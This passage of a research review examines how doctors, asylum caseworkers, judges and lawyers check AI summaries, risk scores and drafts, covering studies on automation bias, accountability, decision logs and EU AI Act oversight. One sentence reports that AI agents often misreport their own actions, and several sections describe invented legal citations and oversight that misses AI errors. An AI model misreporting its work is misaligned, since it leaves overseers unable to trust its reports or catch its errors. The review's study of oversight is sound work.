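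Four of those 187 claims appear to have been wrong. Some relied on outdated information that a newer note contradicted. A link would not expose such a mistake, because it would lead to a real note that supports the claim. The reader would need a link to the newer note, which the AI had not taken into account.

Links from a summary to its sources can also fail to reveal omissions. In the invented case, the sentence about pneumonia might link to the scan report. If the doctor opens the full report, she may see the lump. If the software shows her only the line that confirms pneumonia, she will check the claim but miss the lump.

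Scout did not make participants overconfident. They rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout than without it, even though their work was at least as good. Gao and colleagues suggest that searching a record by hand gives people a sense of familiarity with it that reading an AI's answer does not. But in the study of agent traces, a better display made people more confident when they missed an error.

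*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which eight physicians were asked 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians had only the record for some patients, and for others they also had an AI summary that listed its sources at the end. Their average accuracy was 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it, which is not a significant difference.

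When physicians had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it without opening the record. They relied on the summary alone for 82.7% of questions about past heart procedures, but only 27.6% of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. Verma and colleagues suggest that physicians find it easier to accept something a summary mentions than to trust that an unmentioned problem doesn't exist.

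This is encouraging because it suggests that doctors know a summary may leave things out. But the questionnaire included a direct question about reasons to avoid the drug, whereas nobody asks the family doctor in the invented case whether the scan showed anything else. A short list of questions that a summary must cover, such as whether any test needs repeating, would give her a similar prompt. If the summary had to include "no follow-up scans needed", the omission would become a false statement that she could check.

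### Whether treatment improves

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies that compared clinicians using language models with clinicians working alone. Only ten studies met the criteria. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates remained high, at about 26–36%. The three studies that measured time showed no overall saving.

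In two of the studies, which scored diagnosis and management together, clinicians with AI did 4.88 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12). The expected range in a new setting was far wider, from 32 points worse to 41 points better. These scores cover AI assistance in general, so they don't show how record summaries affect patients' treatment.

No published trial appears to have given some clinicians AI summaries of patient records and measured whether they then made better treatment decisions. The closest evidence is the opinion of two raters in *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting*, who judged how 100 AI drafts of pre-anaesthesia assessments would affect decisions. They expected a positive effect in 34.5% of their ratings, no effect in 49% and a negative effect in 16.5%. The trial of AI Consult in Kenya did follow patients, but that system comments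 on a clinician's notes and doesn't summarise the record.

The effect on treatment probably depends on whether doctors read the summary as well as the record or instead of it. Suppose a doctor who searches the record misses a decisive fact in 12 of 100 patients, and an AI summary omits it in 8. If she reads only the summary, she misses the fact in 8 patients instead of 12. If she also searches the record as carefully as before, and her misses are unrelated to the AI's omissions, she misses it in about 1. But doing both would save her no time, and most hospitals buy these tools to save time.

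Writing a summary may also help doctors remember the patient. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, cites the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. It warns that clinicians who leave their notes to AI may remember less about their patients. If so, even an error-free AI summary could make a doctor slower to recognise a problem the next day.

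NYU Langone plans a randomized trial that will give only some clinicians its summary tool. The trial will measure the quality of clinicians' notes and the time they spend on them, so it may show whether the tool is worth using for paperwork, but not whether it improves patients' treatment.

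## What happens when lawyers, judges and officials rely on AI summaries and scores

In 2024 the Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, tested AI summaries of its interviews with asylum seekers. Like hospitals, it measured time more carefully than decisions. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and a caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim may send someone back to danger.

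### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week phases, in which 60 and then 45 caseworkers had the summaries and 15 worked without them. By their own logs, caseworkers with a summary took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without one.

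Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot can't show how many faulty summaries caseworkers would have noticed. If the ministry dropped this check, caseworkers would receive about 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000, and if they caught half, they would miss 45. If the ministry kept it, the specialists' time would have to be subtracted from the 23 minutes saved.

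Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey after the first phase. Twenty (77%) said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 11 (42%) felt it gave them the right amount of information. Six (23%) were not fully confident in the information in it, even though specialists had already approved it. To find out whether these doubts were justified, the evaluators would have had to compare each caseworker's confidence with the accuracy of the summary they read.

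The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result, as we would expect from the argument about the effort verification takes.

The evaluators measured decision quality, but not in much depth. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions with the asylum service's usual quality-assurance tool and upheld a similar proportion in both groups. The evaluation doesn't report the proportions or the sample size. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Even if reviewers had checked all of them and upheld about 80%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 percentage points, so a modest fall in quality could have gone unnoticed.

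The evaluators checked for overreliance by interviewing caseworkers, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decision. But people are poor judges of such influence, like the doctors who thought the faulty draft messages were safe to use.

The ministry also argues that the tool can't decide a claim. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes it as an aid to casework that keeps a human in the loop. That rules out an automatic refusal, but a summary can still affect how a person reads the evidence. For example, an applicant might first say that the police held her for two days, then correct this to three after a mix-up with the interpreter. If the summary keeps only "two days" and she later writes "three days" in a statement, the caseworker may take this as a sign that she is lying.

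A legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law website, makes a similar objection. It classes the Home Office's tools as ones that write new text for the decision-maker, rather than ones that index the existing evidence.

The ministry's other tool finds and summarises official information about conditions in applicants' home countries. Its designers required caseworkers to open the full document as well as the summary. The tool saved caseworkers an average of 37 minutes per case, and 79% of respondents in the survey were confident that it represented the documents accurately. The evaluators used the same kind of sample as before and again found no sign of a change in decision quality.

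According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the Home Office was not yet using the interview summaries operationally, but the legal opinion describes both tools as in use. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for an independent investigation, and for full guidance for caseworkers before any further use.

### Legal research and drafting

Researchers have measured the quality of legal work more directly by giving law students realistic tasks and having the results graded. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomized trial of this kind, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

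Daniel Schwarcz and another team then tested two newer kinds of tool in *AI-Powered Lawyering*: o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent, a legal research product. Vincent uses retrieval-augmented generation, meaning that it looks up legal sources and bases its answer on them. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan Law School's magazine, each of 127 students completed two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. The tasks included writing to a client and analysing a complaint.

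Both o1-preview and Vincent significantly improved the quality of the students' work. Productivity, which combines quality and speed, rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 34–140% with o1-preview and 38–115% with Vincent. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports the researchers' view that the study provided the first evidence of a consistent gain in quality across varied legal tasks.

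Students using o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but included some invented material. When they used Vincent, they included about as much invented material as they did without AI.

Lawyers still can't trust a tool just because it looks up sources. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools of this type hallucinated 17–33% of the time. The higher rate doesn't show that the students caught most of Vincent's errors before handing in their work, because Magesh and colleagues tested other products with other questions, and counted false or unsupported statements as well as invented cases. They also graded the tools' answers, whereas Schwarcz's team graded the students' finished work.

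A newer trial by Schwarcz and colleagues addresses the worry from the last section that people remember less when an AI does the writing. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, about 100 students took part, and those who used AI in the early stages understood the underlying law just as well afterwards. AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. Schwarcz says this is because the students better understood the relevant rules and cases, so they seem to have learned the law by reading an AI's account of it.

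Neither trial appears to have tested a checkpoint. It would be useful to give every student the same AI and require only half of them to look up each authority before submitting. Without that comparison, nobody knows how much of the remaining invented content the requirement would remove, or how much of the time the AI saves would be spent on the checks.

### Risk scores as very short summaries

A risk score reduces a defendant's file to a number or two. The Public Safety Assessment, which some American courts use after an arrest, draws on nine factors, including the person's age and criminal history. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and includes a warning flag for violent crime. A formula turns these into a recommendation about release.

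A judge can easily check a score's inputs, for instance by confirming an old conviction, but not the prediction itself. If Fok and Weld are right, such a score should do little to improve decisions. A large randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, let researchers test this.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court officials who decide on release saw the scores and recommendation in a random half of first hearings. They could release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or set cash bail. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scores moved decisions modestly toward the recommendation. The table shows the effect on people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime.

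| Decision | Score shown | Score not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

The different decisions did not measurably improve outcomes. Across all cases, 28% of people committed a new crime before their case ended when officials had the scores, compared with 27% when officials did not. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

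They offer two tentative explanations. The scores predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail also seemed to deter very few people. The researchers estimate that the decision changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented misconduct in at most about 5% of cases.

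The crime rate alone can't show whether officials became better at choosing whom to release. That is hard to measure because when a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used the random assignment to get around it in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025).

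Suppose that with the scores, judges give signature bonds to 60 of every 100 people arrested, and 50 of those 60 commit no new crime. Without the scores, judges also give signature bonds to 60, but only 45 commit no new crime. Because chance decided which cases got a score, the two groups should contain the same number of people who would commit no new crime if released. The judges with scores released five more of these people, so they must have set unnecessary bail for five fewer. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing which people had unnecessary bail set.

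Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, either overall or for each kind of mistake (unnecessary bail and release followed by a new crime). The judge still went against the recommendation in at least a quarter of cases.

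The results also count against removing the judge. No group in the trial had its cases decided by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for its likely results, but even that range showed the score imposing clearly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. Llama 3, a language model given the same inputs, was also harsher than the judge. Both systems are old and simple by current standards, but the argument against human review still depends on the AI being more accurate than the reviewer.

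Which system is better also depends on how much weight unnecessary bail gets. Ben-Michael and colleagues were confident that the judge was better than the score alone if one unnecessary bail order is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, the evidence was ambiguous, and the score alone was not clearly better at any weighting they tried.

They then looked for a rule about when to show the recommendation. The best one they found was to show it only for people with several serious risk factors, which would cut wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

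### Warnings about a score's limits

When judges can't check a risk score, a court can at least warn them about its limits. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allows judges to consider risk scores at sentencing only if the accompanying report includes written warnings, one of which is that the company behind the score keeps its method secret.

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested whether such warnings affect bail decisions. They showed 878 Americans with jury experience 50 real past cases along with a machine's prediction, and asked them whether to grant bail. The warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence, but did not change their decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

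The result did not change when the researchers put the warnings into plain language, told people how inaccurate the predictions were, or included more violent crimes. It also did not change when they dropped the step in which people first decided without the machine, so answering first does not explain it.

Strong graphical warnings had a clear effect only when combined with feedback and payment for right answers. People then followed the advice less, but mainly when it was closer to the truth. This is worse than the result for the invented aid that makes people suspicious, which at least led them to reject bad advice as well as good.

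These were lay people. A judge who has seen hundreds of scores, each with the same warning, may read the warning differently or stop reading it.

### Two orders that skipped review

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Both courts already had checkpoints for catching errors.

Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, ruled on June 30 in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research. Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the courts' administrative office that the intern had no permission to do this and told nobody. At the time, Neals had given his ban on generative AI only as a spoken instruction.

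The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* reports that Judge Neals's opinion misquoted the defendants, attributed quotations to earlier decisions that did not contain them, and said courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had in fact dismissed. The company's lawyers pointed out the mistakes in a letter on July 22, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, 23 days after issuing it.

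Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued an order on July 20 that paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise public information from the case file. The order referred to parties and four other people who did not appear in the case, misquoted the state law and made factual claims that the record did not support. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors, and Wingate replaced the order on July 23.

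In both courts, a draft normally went through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. The software uses AI, so clerks had to verify its work as well. Both judges wrote that staff had mistakenly posted an early draft before any of this review. The two cases therefore show that a checkpoint is useless if a document can reach the public without passing through it, but they are not evidence that reviewers miss AI errors.

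Neals has since put the AI ban in writing and strengthened the review process. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must print each cited case and attach it to the final version.

The printouts would help catch mistakes like those in the New Jersey opinion, since a reader could look for the quotation or the outcome on the page. They would have done little to prevent the main errors in Wingate's own order, which concerned the parties, the statute and the facts. The second clerk would have to catch those by comparing the draft with the case file.

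Another advantage of printouts is that a draft without them is visibly unfinished. This matters because neither letter explains how an early draft was posted, and extra levels of review won't help if staff can skip them all again. A system that blocked publication of an order until a named person had confirmed each check would address skipped reviews more directly, although the person could still confirm a check they had not done.

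The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) told the Senate that its interim guidance to judges recommends independently verifying all AI output. It sent out the guidance on July 31, about a week after the withdrawals. The office also said it did not systematically track cases in which judges acted over AI errors in court filings. Senator Charles Grassley, who had questioned both judges, praised them for admitting the mistakes but called for more permanent rules, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

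### Counting invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of AI errors in court in an online database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles him. The database goes back to *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which a New York judge fined two lawyers over cases that ChatGPT had made up.

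According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the database contained 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Of the American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. A separate British tracker has reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

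The trend in AI hallucinations in court filings can look alarming or reassuring, depending on the period. *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (Legal Reader, 2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. These reports can both be true if the number peaked early in the year.

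Neither trend shows whether lawyers are getting better at checking. When a lawyer finds an invented case in a draft and deletes it, no court writes a decision, so successful checks never enter the database. Failed checks enter it only if someone notices the error and the court discusses it. The following hypothetical figures show how misleading the count can be.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
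| Drafts with an invented citation | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share caught before filing | 90% | 95% |
| Faulty documents filed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Cases in the database, if courts discuss half | 500 | 1,000 |

The count doubles even though lawyers have halved the share of errors they miss. The count could also fall while checking got worse, for example if AI tools invented fewer cases or judges grew tired of writing about them. Wang and colleagues found a related problem in public records of AI incidents, which seldom describe the interaction between the user and the AI in detail. Likewise, a court decision may record that a citation was false but not whether anyone tried to look it up.

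Most of the American entries also involve people without a lawyer, who have no firm to set up a checkpoint for them. Only 116 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers record a professional sanction.

The database is more useful for seeing what kinds of error get through. Legal Reader describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for it in a legal database and a false quotation by searching the text of the judgment, but she has to read the case to catch a misdescription.

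Misdescriptions take more work to find, so courts and opponents probably overlook more of them, and their true share may be well above 26%. Other errors are even harder to detect. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, warns of AI arguments that quietly hurt the client even when every case they cite is real and every quotation is exact.

Courts have mostly responded to the errors that are easiest to define. UNC Law Library mentions a new rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, but not that the authorities support the argument.

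### How legal work differs from medicine

Much legal work has no agreed right answer. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had pairs of experts grade AI answers to 101 professional questions in law and finance. The pairs agreed only moderately on whether an answer met the grading criteria, scoring 0.589 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. There was more agreement on the criteria themselves, as independent experts endorsed 93.9% of them.

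The error detection rate works well for invented citations but badly for weak arguments, because researchers can't count missed errors until they agree on what the errors are. Medical researchers sometimes have the same difficulty, for instance when rating how harmful an AI's decision might have been. But a later scan or blood test can often settle a medical dispute, and few legal disputes have an equivalent test.

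Feedback is also slower in law, and some never arrives. The Dane County researchers followed cases for two years after the last hearing, but even then no judge could learn how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. A caseworker who refuses an asylum claim may never find out what happened to the applicant. These officials therefore get very little of the feedback that Berger and colleagues consider important.

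Law is better protected than medicine in one respect, because court cases usually have an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes, while no one has a comparable job of challenging a discharge summary. The defendants' lawyers found the errors in both withdrawn orders, within three days in Mississippi and about three weeks in New Jersey.

However, an opponent looks for mistakes that hurt their own side. If an AI's research memo leaves out the precedent that would have won a tenant's case, the landlord's lawyer has little reason to mention it, although American ethics rules require lawyers to disclose binding authority that goes directly against their client's position. Many official decisions also involve no opponent when the error is made. An asylum seeker's lawyer can challenge a misleading summary only after learning that the caseworker used one.

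## Whether logs and written reasons improve a decision or only record it

An asylum seeker's lawyer could learn from a decision log that the caseworker had used an AI summary. Keeping the log could also change the decision, because a caseworker who expects to explain a refusal may read the transcript more carefully. A log can help someone trace an error months later even if it didn't prevent the error, and it can make a caseworker think harder even if nobody reads it.

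### Expecting to answer for a decision

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify one's actions to others. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether it reduces automation bias in a simulated flight task. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less of this bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result with 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students made more identification errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but accountability eliminated the difference.

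Professional pilots are a better guide to doctors and lawyers, and making them accountable helped less. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that holding pilots accountable in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may already feel so responsible that a further demand adds little. That would also explain why telling Chinese physicians they were fully responsible did not improve their diagnoses.

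Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and set out when it makes people think more self-critically. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it. Their audience should care more about how they decide than what they decide, and they should not know its views, because people tend to tell an audience what it wants to hear. Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He thinks most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

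A log that a doctor fills in at the end of a shift meets few of these conditions. She may have known all day that she would have to fill it in, but by the time she writes, she has acted on her decisions and has a reason to defend them. She probably also knows what the hospital wants to read. If managers open the log only after a patient comes to harm, they will care mostly about the result.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe a related problem with the experiments, which is that participants usually didn't know what their evaluators considered a good procedure and so had to prepare for any objection. Employees usually know what their evaluators expect, so they may conform to accepted practice even when it is poor. For example, a doctor who learns that reviewers accept "consistent with guidelines" as a reason can write it every time.

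Patil and colleagues also describe evidence for asking people to explain their process. In one experiment, it improved the calibration of their probability judgements, as an aid against false confidence should. In another, the best kind of accountability depended on the task. Being accountable for results made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks that required weighing many features together. Checking a dose resembles the first kind, and deciding whether a frail patient can go home resembles the second.

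### Judges who write their reasons first

Experiments with Chinese judges show how much the timing of a written reason can matter. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, gave 81 judges a case about a poor man who injured someone with his motorcycle while rushing his wife, who was in labour, to hospital. The law required him to pay full compensation, which he could not easily afford. All the judges wrote reasons, some before deciding and others afterwards.

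| | Decided, then wrote reasons | Wrote reasons, then decided |
|---|---|---|
| Awarded full compensation | 14 of 44 (32%) | 24 of 37 (65%) |
| Average award | 138,402 yuan | 183,490 yuan |
| Average confidence in the decision | 69% | 56% |

Both groups left a written record, but the judges who wrote their reasons before deciding followed the law about twice as often, a difference of 33 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 54). Following the law more often doesn't always mean deciding better, and Liu deliberately chose a close case in which many people would sympathise with the defendant. Still, the result suggests that reasons written after a decision may do little more than record it.

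The judges who wrote first were also less confident than the others, so there was no sign that writing first gave them false confidence. Liu suggests that the others convinced themselves of the verdicts they had already given. But every group wrote reasons in this case, so writing beforehand may instead have lowered confidence while writing afterwards left it unchanged.

Liu told some of another 52 judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasoning, but that the judges would not be named. There was no visible difference between the decisions of judges who expected this audience and those of the rest. The anonymity may have removed any pressure to think harder.

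In a later experiment, 145 judges read about a woman who was robbed, drove after the robbers and killed one of them. They had to decide whether she had exceeded legitimate self-defence and, if so, what sentence to give. Some also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken, which should have made no difference. The table shows the average sentence in years.

| | Money was a bribe | No mention of a bribe | Gap | Average confidence |
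|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided directly | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 | 71.6% |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 64.4% |
| Waited one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 65.7% |

Writing reasons and a compulsory one-minute wait each reduced the effect of the irrelevant fact by about three-quarters. If the wait works as well as writing, the benefit comes from stopping to think, and the written text is a by-product. The evidence is too weak to be sure, because the reduction was only marginally significant for writing and just short of marginally significant for waiting. The wait also barely narrowed the gap in conviction rates, which was about 14 percentage points with the wait and 15 without it, although neither gap was significant.

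Liu asked the judges who wrote first for the legal and factual reasons that could justify each of the two possible verdicts, whereas most logs require reasons only for the choice made. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against an AI's answer also made people less likely to accept wrong answers. A log might therefore work better if people had to record the best reason to decide the other way.

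Writing did not make judges disregard relevant facts. In a theft case, half of them learned that the defendant had a recent theft conviction, which is grounds for a longer sentence under Chinese law. These judges gave sentences about a year longer under all three procedures. Their confidence did not fall when they wrote first, perhaps because their sympathies did not conflict with the law.

None of these judges had AI advice, which is usually relevant and often right. Writing reasons first might therefore weaken the influence of good advice as well as bad. Judges who wrote reasons also took longer to decide the robbery case, at 322 seconds compared with 206 for those who decided directly. A doctor who took an extra 116 seconds on each of 30 AI recommendations a day would spend nearly an hour more on them.

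Having someone else write the reasons may be worse than having no written reasons. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, reports that judges' biases grew stronger when they delegated the writing, much as American judges leave drafts to law clerks. Hospitals and law firms may be tempted to have an AI fill in the log to save time. The professional would then skip the writing that might have exposed a weak decision, but would still get a fluent justification for it.

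### What written reasons leave out

A reviewer who reads a log assumes that the stated reasons are the ones that mattered. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016), 32 American federal judges spent 55 minutes on a real appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. According to Liu's thesis, the judges were more likely to convict the less sympathetic defendant, but their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the irrelevant facts.

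Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, found that precedent affected the decisions of 48 Chinese judges, who did not cite it in their reasons. The judges had a good reason to leave it out, because China prohibits them from citing earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges may use various legal techniques to justify decisions biased by improper influences.

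The same could happen with AI advice. A doctor who changes her diagnosis because of an AI may cite only the scan and the blood test, especially if the hospital tells doctors not to rely on the AI. A reviewer would then think she had reached the diagnosis independently. Recording her first opinion, the AI's advice and her final decision, with the time of each, would be more informative, because a reviewer could see whether she had moved towards the AI's answer, whatever reason she gave. Software should directly record what the AI did, because AI agents often misreport their own actions.

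### When only one choice needs a reason

Some rules require a reason only from people who depart from a recommendation. In 2011, Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score when deciding on bail. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default became release without cash bail, and judges had to give a reason only if they set cash bail.

The legislature wanted more people released, so it required judges to give a reason for deciding otherwise. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that judges drifted back towards their old habits. The economist Alex Albright found that, despite the duty to give a reason, judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

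A hospital that asks doctors to explain only why they rejected AI advice creates a similar pressure to accept it and produces a misleading record. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and doctors reject 15 of the wrong ones and 25 of the right ones. For simplicity, assume that rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision.

A reviewer who reads the log sees 40 rejections, of which 25 were mistakes, and may conclude that doctors should trust the AI more. The log does not show the 35 wrong recommendations that doctors accepted. To find those, she would have to review accepted recommendations too. About 3.6% of them are wrong, so a random sample of 200 would include about seven errors.

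If the extra paperwork deterred doctors from making a fifth of their rejections, right and wrong alike, they would reject five fewer right recommendations and accept three more wrong ones. Accuracy would rise from 94.0% to 94.2%. Patients would still be worse off if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Daniel Sokol's advice to record a reason for accepting as well as for rejecting avoids this pressure to accept, but it requires much more writing.

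### Learning from the record

A log that has no effect on today's decision can still improve later ones if someone studies it. The best evidence on what to record comes from forecasting. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month tournament in which more than a thousand people predicted world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. They could answer up to 137 questions and update their forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for how they reached their forecasts, for the accuracy of the forecasts, for both or for neither.

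Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who were not. Accountability for accuracy worked better than accountability for process, and its advantage grew over the ten months. This qualifies Lerner and Tetlock's advice, which drew largely on short experiments in which people had little chance to learn from their results. But explanations written by forecasters who were accountable for process did more to improve the accuracy of other people's forecasts.

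A log of reasons may help colleagues more than it helps the person who writes it. To improve their judgement, doctors also need to find out whether they were right, so someone has to add the outcome, such as a biopsy result or a readmission, to the entry later. Lawyers and asylum caseworkers often have no such outcome to add.

Penda Health in Kenya comes closest to showing that recording clinicians' responses to AI can change practice. Its clinicians left fewer of the AI's red warnings unresolved after Penda began using the records to coach them. Penda improved the software at the same time, however, so the coaching may not explain the whole change.

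How people record an error also affects what others can learn from it. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that organisations tend to turn each failure into another prohibition. In their example, an AI follows a rule to show empathy to upset customers and annoys one who wants to know the refund amount. If staff record that empathy was wrong, the AI may stop showing it when it would help. A record that the AI misjudged what the customer needed shows staff what it should check next time.

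The equivalent in a hospital would be to record that an AI calculated a dose from an old kidney test, not just that the dose was too high. Staff could then have the AI check the date of the test before it suggests any drug that the kidneys remove. Li and Zhao offer an argument and a method, but no experiment to show that such records reduce errors.

Lasting records tied to named people can discourage honesty about failures. China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment* reports that some Chinese judges write as little as possible because fuller reasons make their mistakes easier to find. A hospital that uses its log to discipline doctors should expect short, safe entries. It could keep the named record for legal claims and remove the names before staff discuss what went wrong, although people in a small department may still recognise the case.

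### Logs and oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires logs and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help courts research and apply the law, systems that help governments examine asylum claims, and many AI medical devices. A research tool used in a private law firm is generally not classed as high-risk.

High-risk systems must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must design each system so that those people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

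Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply to systems used in courts and asylum decisions from August 2026, and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

The required logs are mainly about the system, and the Act does not generally require a judge or doctor to record why they accepted the system's output. Six months may also be too short to learn from mistakes. The researchers in Dane County followed cases for two years after the last hearing, and a court that deleted its logs after six months could not compare them with two-year results.

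The policy scholar Ben Green objects to relying on human oversight at all. In 2022, after reviewing 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, he argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect. More seriously, he argued, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to frontline staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its form of oversight works before the public reviews the proposal.

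Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* similarly warns that oversight can become "procedural theater". It cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that automation bias can distort a decision even when a human formally makes it. The physicians in Pakistan who followed planted errors and the testers who approved dangerous commands show how easily this can happen.

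Defenders of oversight can reply that people sometimes do better than the system they oversee, as when the judge in Dane County imposed less unnecessary cash bail than following the risk score alone would have. They can add that the AI Act doesn't rely on oversight alone, since it also requires developers to manage risks and meet accuracy standards. Green's objection is strongest where a human signature is the main safeguard, as in the Home Office's assurance to Parliament that a person makes every asylum decision.

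Logs could supply some of the evidence Green asks for. If a court recorded a judge's first view, the AI's suggestion and the final ruling, researchers could measure how often oversight changed the outcome and, in cases with a clear right answer, whether the change was an improvement. They could not measure this from logs of system events alone.
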